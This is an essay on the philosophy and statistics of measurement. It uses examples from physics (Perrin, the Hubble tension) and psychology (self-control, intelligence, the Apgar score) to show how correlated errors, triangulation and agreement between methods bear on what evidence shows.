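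Suppose three thermometers are equally accurate, but the errors of the first two correlate at 0.8, perhaps because the same factory calibrated them. The best weights for averaging the readings are about 26% for each of these two and 47% for the third, so the first two together count for little more than one thermometer.

The best weights depend on both the accuracy of the measurements and the correlation between their errors. If the errors of the thermometers with variances of 1 and 4 correlate at 0.5, the less accurate thermometer should get no weight. If they correlate more strongly, its weight should be negative. Its error is then largely a magnified copy of the better thermometer's error, so subtracting a little of its reading cancels some of that error.

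But these weights depend on how the errors correlate, which researchers seldom know. If the researcher studying shyness trusts the one-factor model, she will weight each standardised score by its loading divided by its error variance. With the loadings she estimated after the parents and teachers had talked, she would give the stranger test 10% of the total weight. If she knew the true loadings and the shared error, she would give it 25%. Equal weights are not ideal either, but in this example they would distort the stranger test's weight less than weights that wrongly assume uncorrelated errors.

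### Two positive tests

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no questions, where the evidence changes a probability. Suppose that 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a positive test result is four times as likely in those who have it as in those who do not. Before any test, the odds that a patient has the disease are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies these odds by 4, giving odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31).

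If a second test that is as informative as the first and independent of it is also positive, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and the probability rises to 0.64. "Independent" here means that the first result does not help to predict the second among patients who have the disease, or among those who do not. If the second test merely repeats the first, for example because the laboratory looked at the same contaminated sample again, a second positive result was certain whether or not the patient has the disease, so the probability stays at 0.31.

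Most pairs of tests are neither fully independent nor exact copies of each other. Suppose each test is positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and that half the time the second result just copies the first. After one positive result, the chance of another is 90% for the sick and 60% for the healthy. A second positive therefore multiplies the odds of sickness by only 1.5 and raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.40, which is much less than half the increase an independent test would give.

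### When repetition is better than variety

According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than less varied evidence, other things being equal (Landes, 2020, *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*). The tests above seem to prove this, but everyone in that example knew how good the tests were. Researchers who do not know whether an instrument works can learn something from using it again.

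Bovens and Hartmann used this idea in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* to construct cases where the thesis fails. In a simplified version of their model, a hypothesis has a probability of 0.10, and each instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one gives a positive result at random 10% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

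One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.19. Positive results from two different instruments raise it to 0.33, but two positive results from the same instrument raise it to 0.57. A randomiser would produce two positives only 1% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument is not a randomiser. If it is reliable, the hypothesis is true. One positive result from each of two instruments is not such good evidence that either instrument is reliable.

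The advantage of repetition depends on how likely each instrument is to be reliable. If the chance is 50%, two instruments give a probability of 0.93 and one instrument used twice gives 0.92. The advantage also depends on how unreliable instruments behave. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that an unreliable source can be systematically biased rather than random, like a witness who will say yes to anything. Suppose one unreliable instrument in ten always gives a positive result and the other nine never do. Using the same instrument twice then adds no information. With the original 10% chance of reliability, the probability stays at 0.19 after the second positive, while positives from two instruments still raise it to 0.33.

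Claveau's version is closer to the kind of fault Campbell worried about. It is also closer to the example of the forehead thermometer in winter, where a second reading repeats the error of the first.

Claveau saved only part of the thesis. When he allowed sources to be partly independent, he found that more independence does not always bring stronger confirmation. Landes replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found still more failures, including some that can occur however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both older models for assuming that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. It considers reliable instruments with some random error and biased ones whose bias does not fix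 every result, which better describes most real thermometers and questionnaires.

These results refute the thesis as a universal rule, but they are a weak objection to Campbell's advice. Bovens and Hartmann also compared other ways to deal with a doubtful instrument, such as calibrating it or finding theoretical reasons to trust it. A researcher who has already done either has less to learn about the instrument by repeating a measurement, and more to gain from a different measurement.

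### Choosing a method or letting methods vote

In the 1890s the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wanted to know what Black households in Philadelphia's Seventh Ward earned. Few had written accounts, so he used each family's own estimate, the usual pay for its members' occupations, the working time they said they lost, and the apparent circumstances of the home, including the rent and any lodgers. He distrusted all four methods, and placed each household in an income bracket using at least three of them, usually giving most weight to the family's own estimate.

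In *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) defend this procedure against "methodological purists", who think that researchers should choose the right method and use only that one. In their model, three methods each place a household in one of four brackets. Each method has a 1/3 chance of finding the correct bracket and a 2/9 chance of yielding each of the other three. A purist therefore has a 1/3, or 27/81, chance of being right. A triangulator takes the answer that most methods give, or picks one at random if all three differ, and has a 29/81 chance of being right.

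The gain is small, but it grows with the number of methods, and with enough of them the triangulator is almost certain to be right. This result assumes that every method is better than chance, which a purist would deny, so Heesen and colleagues also consider a case where one method is always right and the other two are pure guesswork. A purist who knows which method works has no reason to triangulate. But a purist who has to pick a method at random is right 8 times in 16, compared with 9 in 16 for the triangulator.

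If the one good method is right only a third of the time, the triangulator is still more likely to be right, by 41/144 to 40/144. This margin is too small to justify paying for two extra methods. But a researcher who already has all three sets of results, and doesn't know which to believe, loses nothing by taking a vote among them.

In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects to choosing at random when the methods disagree, and recommends withholding judgement instead. In the first example, all three methods give different answers about 36% of the time, and a triangulator who then guesses is right in only 27% of those cases, compared with 41% when at least two methods agree. Withholding judgement seems better for a scientist who can wait for more evidence, but someone who must decide today which households receive help may have to guess.

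The model also assumes that the methods are independent, which is a more serious limit. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. If the two useless methods in their second example always gave the same guess, they would outvote the good method whenever they differed from it. The triangulator's chance of being right would fall from 9/16 to 1/4, while the purist who picks a method at random would still be right half the time. Heesen and colleagues suggest counting methods that almost always agree as one. This works when researchers notice the overlap, which is hard when the methods look different. Du Bois's second and third methods both depended on what the family said about its occupations, so a single false statement could have affected both.

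### Perrin and the number of molecules

Physicists and chemists argued through most of the nineteenth century about whether matter consists of atoms and molecules. The French physicist Jean Perrin did much to end the argument by showing that measurements of many unrelated phenomena give roughly the same value for Avogadro's number, N. This is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule, such as 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen.

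Perrin's own experiments used Brownian motion, the irregular and never-ending movement of microscopic grains in a liquid. He prepared equal-sized grains of gamboge, a dried plant resin, and counted under a microscope how many floated at different heights in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does on a mountain. Perrin assumed that a grain behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion. It follows that

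ln(n₀/n) = N × w × h / (R × T)

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at two levels a height h apart, w is the weight of a grain minus the weight of the water it displaces, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Everything except N can be measured.

In round numbers, a column of pure oxygen at 20 °C would become half as dense with every 5.4 kilometres of height. If gamboge grains in water become half as numerous with every 0.03 millimetres, a distance 180 million times smaller, then a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces must be 180 million times the mass of an oxygen molecule. If this difference is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, an oxygen molecule has a mass of about 4.4 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 7.2 × 10²³ molecules.

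A completely different method uses the decay of radium. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had found that a gram of radium emits about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second, each from an atom that breaks up. Half of any quantity of radium was thought to disappear in 2,000 years, so a fraction of 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ breaks up every second. A gram therefore contains (3.4 × 10¹⁰) / (1.09 × 10⁻¹¹), or about 3.1 × 10²¹ atoms. Multiplying by radium's atomic weight of 226.5 gives N = 7.06 × 10²³.

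Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, collected these and other results:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, with the exact law of compressibility | 6 |
| Thinning out of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Distance that grains wander in a given time | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Mobility of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
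| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge of droplets condensed on ions | 6 to 9 |
| Charge of fine dust in gases | 6.4 |
| Charge carried by alpha particles from radium | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium disappears | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

By 1913, Perrin had thirteen values for Avogadro's number, all between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. He thought any unprejudiced person would be strongly impressed by this agreement across such varied phenomena. If there were no molecules, there would be no obvious reason for measurements on resin grains and radium to agree so closely.

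The list did less well as an estimate of N. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³, so the 7.05 that Perrin considered most probable in 1909 was 17% too high. The eight single values in the table average 6.68, which is 0.66 too high. Their scatter suggests that the average would typically have been wrong by only about 0.16 if their errors had been independent and centred on the true value.

Some of the methods shared inputs. All three values from Brownian motion required the radius of a grain. The calculation from heights uses the cube of the radius, so a radius 5% too small would make N 17% too high. Einstein noticed that Perrin's value was higher than the one Max Planck had derived from the radiation of hot bodies, and suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of his grains. All three radium values were proportional to the same count of alpha particles. Rutherford and Geiger had checked this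 count by recording electrical impulses and by counting flashes on a screen, but it was still about 7% too low, which lowered all three values by the same proportion.

The close match between 7.05 for the grains and 7.06 for radium was partly luck. Using radium's half-life of about 1,600 years and the modern count of alpha particles, the radium calculation gives roughly 6.0. Perrin also argued that the results could not have influenced one another, even unconsciously, and pointed out that Marcel Moulin had calculated the helium figure only after Perrin had published. That order shows that Moulin's figure did not influence Perrin, but Perrin's figure could still have influenced Moulin.

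### What the agreement proved

Perrin called the combined evidence a proof of molecular reality. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is a proof and how it works. Coko lists their conflicting accounts in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. Wesley Salmon held that the agreement among the measurements pointed to a common cause. Nancy Cartwright held that Perrin inferred the most probable cause, and Deborah Mayo held that he severely tested the molecular explanation of Brownian motion.

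Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, argues that Perrin's main achievement was to give the quantities of the kinetic theory "empirical grounding", not to establish that molecules exist. In his view, scientists require every important quantity in a theory to be measurable in some circumstances, and require different ways of measuring it to agree. These measurements can rely on the theory itself. For example, a physicist can compare two masses by hanging them from a pulley and measuring their acceleration, but calculating the ratio of the masses this way depends on Newton's laws being true. Perrin likewise used the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to calculate N from counts of grains.

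The theory could have failed, although this reasoning may sound circular. In the 1820s and 1830s the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour to determine atomic weights. His results contradicted those from other methods, and he wrote that he would like to remove the word "atom" from science. Van Fraassen also points out that Perrin's calculations treated molecules as perfectly hard and elastic balls, which physicists already knew to be wrong. The agreement can hardly have proved that molecules were like that.

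Chen and Hricko argue in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that anyone who can determine how many particles a given amount of a substance contains has good reason to believe the particles exist. On their account, Perrin showed that matter consists of discrete particles too small to see, but he did not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, because he used both to find that number.

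The first half of this argument is persuasive, because Perrin's various methods shared the claim that matter comes in countable pieces, and physicists kept that claim when they abandoned the hard-ball model. The second half is too strict, because agreement between determinations of N can confirm the theories behind them even though no single determination can. If Einstein's formula for how far grains wander had been badly wrong, it would probably not have given 7.15 when the radium calculation gave 7.06. Coko therefore holds that the agreement supported both the values and the assumptions used to obtain them.

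Coko also gives reasons why this particular agreement convinced people, including that the results were numbers, that they were close when they could easily have been far apart, and that the methods relied on different theories. These reasons support the existence of molecules better than they support an exact number of them. A critic who doubted that N existed had no reason to expect the values to lie within even a factor of ten of one another, so errors of 17% hardly weakened Perrin's case.

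Coko also describes the account of Robert Hudson, who denies that Perrin relied on several methods in this way. Hudson thinks Perrin had one reliable method, the thinning out of grains with height, and used it to test the others. Perrin's remarks partly support this, since he praised several results for being close to his own value, 7.05, and kept that value instead of taking an average. But his argument for the existence of molecules rested on the diversity of the phenomena, and his favourite method was a poor standard for the others. For example, Planck's value of 6.1 was nearly right, but Perrin averaged it with the 7.7 that Hendrik Lorentz had obtained from similar data, and was pleased that the result, 6.9, was so close to his own.

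## When measurements disagree, or agree without a single cause

Perrin's values for Avogadro's number agreed closely, but measurements of what is supposed to be one quantity often disagree. One instrument may be faulty, or several may share an unnoticed error. The measurements may be of two different quantities with the same name, or the theory that connects them may be wrong. The readings alone rarely show which explanation is right. Astronomers currently face this problem in measuring how fast the universe is expanding, and psychologists in measuring self-control.

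### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding today, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). If it is 70, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second.

Astronomers can read a galaxy's speed from its light, but they have to measure its distance in steps, called the distance ladder. They first use geometry to find the distances of a few nearby objects, such as the galaxy NGC 4258, where clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole. From these distances they work out the true brightness of certain stars, such as Cepheids, whose brightness is related to how fast they pulsate. They then use the stars to find the distances of galaxies in which a Type Ia supernova has exploded. This tells them the true brightness of these supernovae, which can be seen much further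 away than the stars. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*, combined many such measurements and obtained a Hubble constant of 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s per megaparsec.

The other estimate comes from the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in this light with a characteristic size. The angle it fills on the sky is roughly

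angle = distance sound had travelled / distance the light has travelled

with both distances scaled to the universe's present size. Cosmologists measure the angle very precisely. They use their standard theory, called ΛCDM, to calculate how far the sound had travelled and how the universe has expanded since. Cai and Wang (2026), in *The Hubble tension*, explain that the early light cannot give today's expansion rate without such a theory. Data from three experiments together give 67.19 ± 0.38.

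The two values differ by 6.31, about seven times their combined uncertainty of √(0.81² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.89. A difference this large would almost never occur by chance if both teams had estimated their errors correctly.

Earlier disputes over the Hubble constant did come from faulty measurements. The first estimates were around 500, which would make the universe about two billion years old, younger than geologists thought the Earth was. Later, astronomers argued for decades over whether the value was nearer 50 or 100. According to Cai and Wang, that argument exposed several sources of error, including how astronomers selected galaxies and calibrated distances.

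A single faulty instrument is a less likely explanation today. Nearby distances would have to be about 9% too short to account for the whole difference. One check replaces Cepheids with red giants, old stars that brighten until helium ignites inside them, which happens at nearly the same brightness in every such star. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) reports that in eight galaxies, the two kinds of star gave distances that differed by only about 0.5% on average, with an uncertainty of about 3%. Several telescopes have also measured the microwave background, with similar results. An estimate of the Hubble constant that does not use the microwave background, but still assumes ΛCDM, gives 68.51 ± 0.58.

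Measurements based on Cepheids and red giants could still share an error. Li, Di Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *CosmoVerse Data Challenge*, point out that both depend on the same geometric distances and essentially the same supernovae. If the distance to NGC 4258 is wrong, for example, both measurements will be wrong in the same direction. Casertano and colleagues tested for some shared errors by leaving out one ingredient at a time. Removing either kind of star hardly changed the result. Replacing the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies changed the result by less than 0.1 but doubled the uncertainty.

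A better test would avoid the ladder altogether. When a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar (the very bright centre of a more distant galaxy), its gravity bends the quasar's light so that we see several images. Light takes longer to reach us by some paths than by others, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. These delays give a distance without any Cepheids or supernovae. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) obtained 71.1 from eleven quasars, with an uncertainty of about 2.4. They hid the result from themselves until they had finished the analysis, so they could not adjust it towards a value they expected.

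This method has its own weakness, because an extra sheet of mass in front of the quasar could change the inferred expansion rate without changing how the images look. The team therefore had to estimate the mass from the motions of stars. An error there would have nothing to do with Cepheids, so the method is a useful check. But 71.1 is about one standard error below the local value and 1.7 standard errors above the early-universe value, so it does not rule out either. Birrer and colleagues combined it with two other methods that avoid the ladder, and the result was still 2.7 standard errors from the value based on the Planck satellite's data. This is evidence against blaming the ladder for the whole disagreement, but it is much weaker than the figure of seven suggests.

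Some measurements with the ladder also give low values. The Carnegie-Chicago Hubble Program, using only data from the James Webb Space Telescope, obtained 68.81 from red giants and 67.80 from another kind of star. The uncertainties are large enough that neither value clearly conflicts with 73.50. Li and colleagues report values between 72.1 and 73.3 from all 35 supernovae with red-giant distances, and found that using only some of these supernovae closely reproduces the lower values.

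Li and colleagues also invited people to make the red-giant measurement. Twenty-two participants submitted 26 analyses, using public data and the same software notebook but choosing their own galaxies and settings. Their values had a median of 77.1 and a standard deviation of 7.4, more than three times the typical reported uncertainty. Many participants were trainees, so the spread does not show how far off professional results are. It is still a problem for defining a quantity by one operation, because people following what looks like a single procedure can make choices that change the answer considerably.

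The two values may differ because one describes our neighbourhood and the other describes the whole universe. If we live in a large region with less matter than average, nearby galaxies will recede faster than the universe as a whole expands, and both values could be correct. *The local void model for the Hubble and BAO tensions* (2026) develops this idea, and treats the disagreement as one between the local measurement and estimates from everywhere else. Cai and Wang reject a void as the full explanation because, under general relativity, such voids are not large and deep enough. The quasars could help settle this because they are too far away for a local void to matter, but the quasar measurement is not yet precise enough.

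The remaining possibility is that the theory is wrong. Suppose something unknown made the early universe expand faster than in ΛCDM. Sound would then have had less time to travel, and the light must have crossed a shorter distance to produce the same angle. A shorter distance implies a higher expansion rate today. If nothing else in the calculation changed, raising the rate from 67.19 to 73.50 would require sound to have travelled about 9% less far. But other things do change, and Cai and Wang write that such proposals tend to fit other observations worse. Cosmologists have not agreed on a replacement. In December 2026, Aarhus Cosmology's *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026) was still testing 24 candidates, one a day.

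A strict operationalist would say that there are two quantities, and that the ΛCDM law equating them now looks false. As with Bridgman's crystal, she could not call either value simply wrong.

### Self-control in questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Psychologists measure self-control in many ways. They ask people whether they resist temptation, or ask their parents and teachers. They offer people a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. They also use "executive function" tasks, such as the Stroop task, in which the word "red" may appear in blue letters and the person has to name the colour of the letters instead of reading the word.

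*A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined 282 samples with 33,564 participants in total. The table gives the average correlation between different measures, including measures of the same kind.

| | Executive tasks | Delayed rewards | Own answers | Others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive tasks | 0.15 | | | |
| Delayed rewards | 0.11 | 0.21 | | |
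| Own answers to questionnaires | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | |
| Others' answers to questionnaires | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is a coherent trait with several dimensions. Their overall average correlation of 0.27 supports this better than the table does, because the average includes pairs of similar questionnaires, whereas questionnaires and executive tasks barely correlate with each other.

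The three-measure calculation used earlier for shyness gives a rough idea of how badly a single quantity fits these figures. If self-control is all that connects people's own answers, others' answers and an executive task, the squared loading of the task is

0.10 × 0.14 / 0.48 ≈ 0.03

Self-control would then account for 3% of the variance in task scores, and two such tasks should correlate at about 0.03. They correlate at 0.15, so they probably share something that the questionnaires don't measure, such as attention or speed. The calculation is approximate because the averages come from different samples, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.15 is wide.

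Faulty tasks could explain some of this. Experimenters like the Stroop task because nearly everyone is slower when the word and colour conflict. A task that affects everyone similarly is good for studying the effect but poor at distinguishing between people, and its low reliability weakens its correlations with everything else. Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Reported Self-control is not Meaningfully Associated with Inhibition-related Executive Function*, tested this explanation with five datasets covering 2,641 people. They compared a popular questionnaire, the Self-Control Scale, with the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which people identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters. The average correlations were between 0.03 and 0.06, and correcting for unreliability raised them only to between 0.05 and 0.08.

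The questionnaires might also agree because they share an error. For example, someone who wants to look disciplined can exaggerate on all of them. But people's own answers correlate almost as well with other people's answers about them (0.48) as with their own answers to another questionnaire (0.50), so this kind of exaggeration cannot be the main reason. A reputation could still affect both sets of answers, for example if a girl's parents have always told her that she is impulsive.

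Wennerhold and Friese, in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*, argue that the two methods measure different things. A questionnaire asks how someone has usually behaved over years and in many situations, while a task records how well they perform when they are trying, during a few minutes with coloured words. Someone may be excellent at ignoring a distracting word and still eat a box of chocolates every evening. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* also treats ratings and tasks as measures of different aspects of control, and distinguishes them along six dimensions.

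Psychologists may also have the wrong theory of what self-control is. They often define it as the ability to override impulses. Wennerhold and Friese cite growing evidence that people with high questionnaire scores do well in life largely because they have good habits, rather than because they often resist temptation. For example, someone who never buys chocolates has no need to resist them. If this is right, we have little reason to expect people with high questionnaire scores to be good at the Stroop task.

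Saunders and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the fault lies with one of the measures or with the concept of self-control. There is no accepted standard to check either against. More data could help. Wennerhold and Friese suggest measuring inhibition repeatedly in daily life instead of once in a laboratory. If the average of many short tasks agreed well with the questionnaire, the earlier disagreement would be mostly due to relying on a single occasion. If the average still disagreed with the questionnaire, it would be harder to maintain that the tasks and the questionnaire measure the same trait.

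We learn less about self-control from the weak correlations than about the universe from the gap of 6.31 between the two values of the Hubble constant. ΛCDM requires those values to be equal, so a difference means that something is wrong. Nobody has a theory of how strongly a questionnaire should correlate with the Stroop task, so a psychologist who finds a correlation of 0.10 can call it disappointing or unsurprising, depending on what she expected.

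### Stegenga's objection

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks cases like these expose a serious gap in the argument for triangulation. In "Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance" (2009), he argued that advice to use several methods helps when the methods agree, but that they often disagree, and the advice does not then tell researchers what to conclude. One of his examples was whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact, a question on which several kinds of evidence conflicted. Results from different methods may also be hard to compare, for example when one is an experiment on animals and another is a record of who fell ill on an aeroplane.

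Stegenga later gave a mathematical version of the objection, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose that three methods each rank three explanations of how a disease spreads:

| Method | Best supported | Second | Least supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | Fine particles in the air | Large droplets | Touch |
| Records of outbreaks | Large droplets | Touch | Fine particles in the air |
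| Tests of surfaces | Touch | Fine particles in the air | Large droplets |

Two of the three methods rank fine particles above droplets, two rank droplets above touch, and two rank touch above fine particles. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle rather than a consistent ranking. Arrow proved that any other way of combining such rankings also breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

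One reply is that researchers often know more than how each method ranks the explanations. If the animal experiments strongly favour fine particles and the other methods barely distinguish between the explanations, fine particles are the most likely explanation. A researcher who knows how likely each result would be under each explanation can combine the evidence by multiplying, as with the two positive medical tests in the previous section. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out. But she needs to know how good each method is and how much the methods' errors overlap, which is often what people are arguing about.

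Heesen and colleagues' vote between methods is also a way to handle disagreement. Nobody has to know which method is best, but the vote can fail when bad methods share an error. Casertano and colleagues used a more elaborate rule. Specialists in each kind of distance measurement voted on which measurements to include before anyone calculated a result, then weighted them by their uncertainties and overlaps. Voting first prevents researchers from dropping a method because they dislike its result.

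Such rules work for measurements that scatter around one value. The usual weighting would combine the two values of the Hubble constant into 68.3 ± 0.3, which would look very precise but lie about six standard errors from the local value and three from the early-universe one. If a theory or an instrument is at fault, this would average a right answer with a wrong one, so cosmologists sensibly look for the fault instead.

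Stegenga seems right that there is no general rule for drawing a conclusion from conflicting evidence. This is a weaker objection to using several methods than it may appear, because a researcher who used only one would not discover the disagreement. If cosmologists had measured only the microwave background, they would have had a precise expansion rate and less reason to question the theory used to calculate it. The objection does count against the claim that more methods will make the answer clearer, since the results may show only that the answer is unknown.

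### Tests that correlate without a common ability

Measurements can agree even when no single cause makes them all rise and fall together. Charles Spearman inferred a general mental ability because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the pattern of correlations roughly fitted his one-factor model. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson produced the same pattern in made-up test scores, which he generated by throwing dice in a procedure that included no general ability.

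Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities, so that a person's level on one doesn't predict her level on any other. Each test draws on 500 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of her levels on those 500. If each ability has a variance of 1, a score has a variance of 500.

Any two tests have about 250 abilities in common, because half of the abilities in the first test will also be in the second. The other abilities contribute nothing to the correlation, since they are independent. The correlation is therefore about

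250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.50

The overlap varies a little by chance, so most pairs of tests have a correlation between 0.47 and 0.53. A psychologist who analysed ten such tests would find that a one-factor model with loadings of about 0.71 fitted well.

The tests do not have to be equally broad. If one draws on a fraction p of the abilities and another on a fraction q, they share about 1,000pq abilities, and their correlation is

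1,000pq / √(1,000p × 1,000q) = √p × √q

This is a product of one number for each test, exactly as in the one-factor model. Tests that draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the abilities would have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The four measures of shyness in the earlier example have the same loadings, so the correlations would also be the same. The tests would therefore pass the check with four measures, which can reveal that two of them share an error.

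In Thomson's model, the sum of all 1,000 abilities could be considered a general quantity. A test that draws on 500 of them correlates with this sum at 0.71, the same as the test's loading. The sum is a good summary of a person and would help an employer predict her score on a new test. But it does not behave like Spearman's ability, because anything that raised Spearman's ability would raise every score. Training one of Thomson's 1,000 abilities raises the sum but leaves the scores on about half of the tests unchanged, because those tests do not use that ability.

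Thomson's model shows that a good fit to the one-factor model cannot establish that the scores have a single cause, even if his own model is false. Nobody has counted small abilities in the mind, and his random selection of them is hardly realistic, because tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension presumably share more abilities than tests of vocabulary and mental rotation.

### Parts that cause one another

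Correlations can also arise because the things measured affect one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed such a model of intelligence in 2006. A child with a good memory learns more words, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, and better reasoning makes it easier to remember what she has learned. Abilities that were unrelated at first would become correlated as children grew up.

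A small version with three abilities shows how this works. Suppose each child starts with independent levels of memory, vocabulary and reasoning, and that each ability settles at

final level = starting level + 0.2 × (sum of the other two final levels)

If a child starts one unit above average in memory and average in vocabulary and reasoning, she ends up 1.11 units above average in memory and 0.28 above in each of the other two. Across many children whose starting levels vary equally, any two final levels correlate at 0.50, just as in Thomson's model. A one-factor model would again fit, although the three abilities have no common cause.

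Experiments can distinguish these explanations where correlations cannot. Suppose a school finds a way to improve children's vocabulary and nothing else:

| Explanation of the correlations | Expected effect on other abilities |
|---|---|
| One general ability causes them all | None |
| Tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities | Higher scores on tests that use the abilities trained |
| The abilities affect one another | Gradual improvement in memory and reasoning |

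The experiment is difficult because teaching vocabulary also gives children practice in concentrating and in taking tests. All three explanations may also be partly right. Still, the experiment would provide better evidence than another correlation of 0.50.

Psychologists have applied network models to mental disorders as well. Worry can keep someone awake, lack of sleep makes him tired, and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate at work, which gives him more to worry about. The symptoms occur together because each leads to the next. A doctor might then improve the other symptoms by treating the insomnia, without treating an underlying disease called depression.

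### The Apgar score

Some scores combine several measurements that need not have anything in common. The American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar introduced a score for newborn babies in 1953. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, response to stimulation, and colour) and adds them up. A baby might get 2 points each for a strong heartbeat, good breathing and a lively response, 1 for weak muscle tone and 0 for bluish skin, for a total of 7.

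Psychologists distinguish reflective measures, which are effects of a quantity, from formative measures, which are its components. Dreves, Blackhart and McBee (2020), in *Do behavioral measures of self-control assess construct-level variance?*, explain that reflective measures should correlate substantially because they share a cause. Formative measures need not correlate, and their total is an index number, like the Dow Jones average of share prices.

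If the Apgar score is simply a summary of how a baby is doing, low correlations between its parts are not a flaw. Breathing and muscle tone both matter, whether or not babies who breathe well also have good muscle tone. Low correlations make it more important to check all five signs. If heart rate predicted the other four perfectly, the midwife would only need to record heart rate.

Leaving out a measure also has different effects for reflective and formative quantities. A researcher who drops one of four reflective measures of shyness still estimates the same shyness, only less accurately, whereas a hospital that drops breathing from the Apgar score has a score for something else. The operationalists were right about formative quantities to this extent, because the choice of components helps define them.

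The five signs do tend to vary together, since a lack of oxygen can affect all of them. A doctor could therefore treat them as reflective measures of oxygen deprivation. She would then have to account for premature babies, who often have weak muscle tone for other reasons. Whether a measure is reflective or formative depends partly on what the investigator wants to know.

Adding up the parts loses information, so two babies with a score of 7 may need different treatment. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, discuss this problem for concepts such as health and quality of life, which cover many things with no common core. Listing the indicators separately in a table is faithful to the concept but makes comparisons difficult. Combining them into one number makes comparisons easy, but the result depends on how much weight each indicator gets. If people live longer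 in one country but have less disability in another, there may be no fact about which country is healthier, and more measurements would not settle the question.

Dreves and colleagues raise the possibility that self-control is formative too. They gave 191 students about a dozen tasks, including holding a hand in iced water, squeezing a handgrip and working on unsolvable puzzles. Most of the correlations were small and not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily miss correlations below 0.20. If self-control is just a collection of separate skills, such as tolerating pain and ignoring distractions, the tasks need not correlate.

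But a psychologist who calls her measures formative should do so before she tests whether they agree. Otherwise she could excuse any bad test that way. She should also say in advance which components make up self-control, why those belong and others do not, and how much each one counts. If self-control is only the total of several skills, she cannot use it to explain why someone has those skills, and a result with the handgrip may not apply to the Stroop task.

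### Whether a quantity must cause its readings

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in "The Concept of Validity" (2004) that psychologists had made validity too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring something if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. On this view, correlations can be evidence of validity but do not define it.

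This definition explains why shoe size does not measure children's vocabulary, however well the two correlate. It also means that a test can be valid without correlating with anything else anyone has measured. The Apgar total does not cause a baby's heartbeat, so on this account the five signs do not measure the total. One can accept Borsboom's definition and still use the score, as long as one regards it as a summary of five measurements. This is a reply to critics who may find the definition too strict because hospitals plainly learn something from the score.

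The requirement allows quantities that are sums or averages. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules, and no single molecule has a temperature. A thermometer still responds to temperature because collisions spread the energy around, so it makes no difference which molecules had the extra energy initially. But in Thomson's model, a person's score on a test depends on which abilities she has. She could be far above average on the sum of all 1,000 abilities and still do badly on a particular test because her strengths lie in the 500 it does not use.

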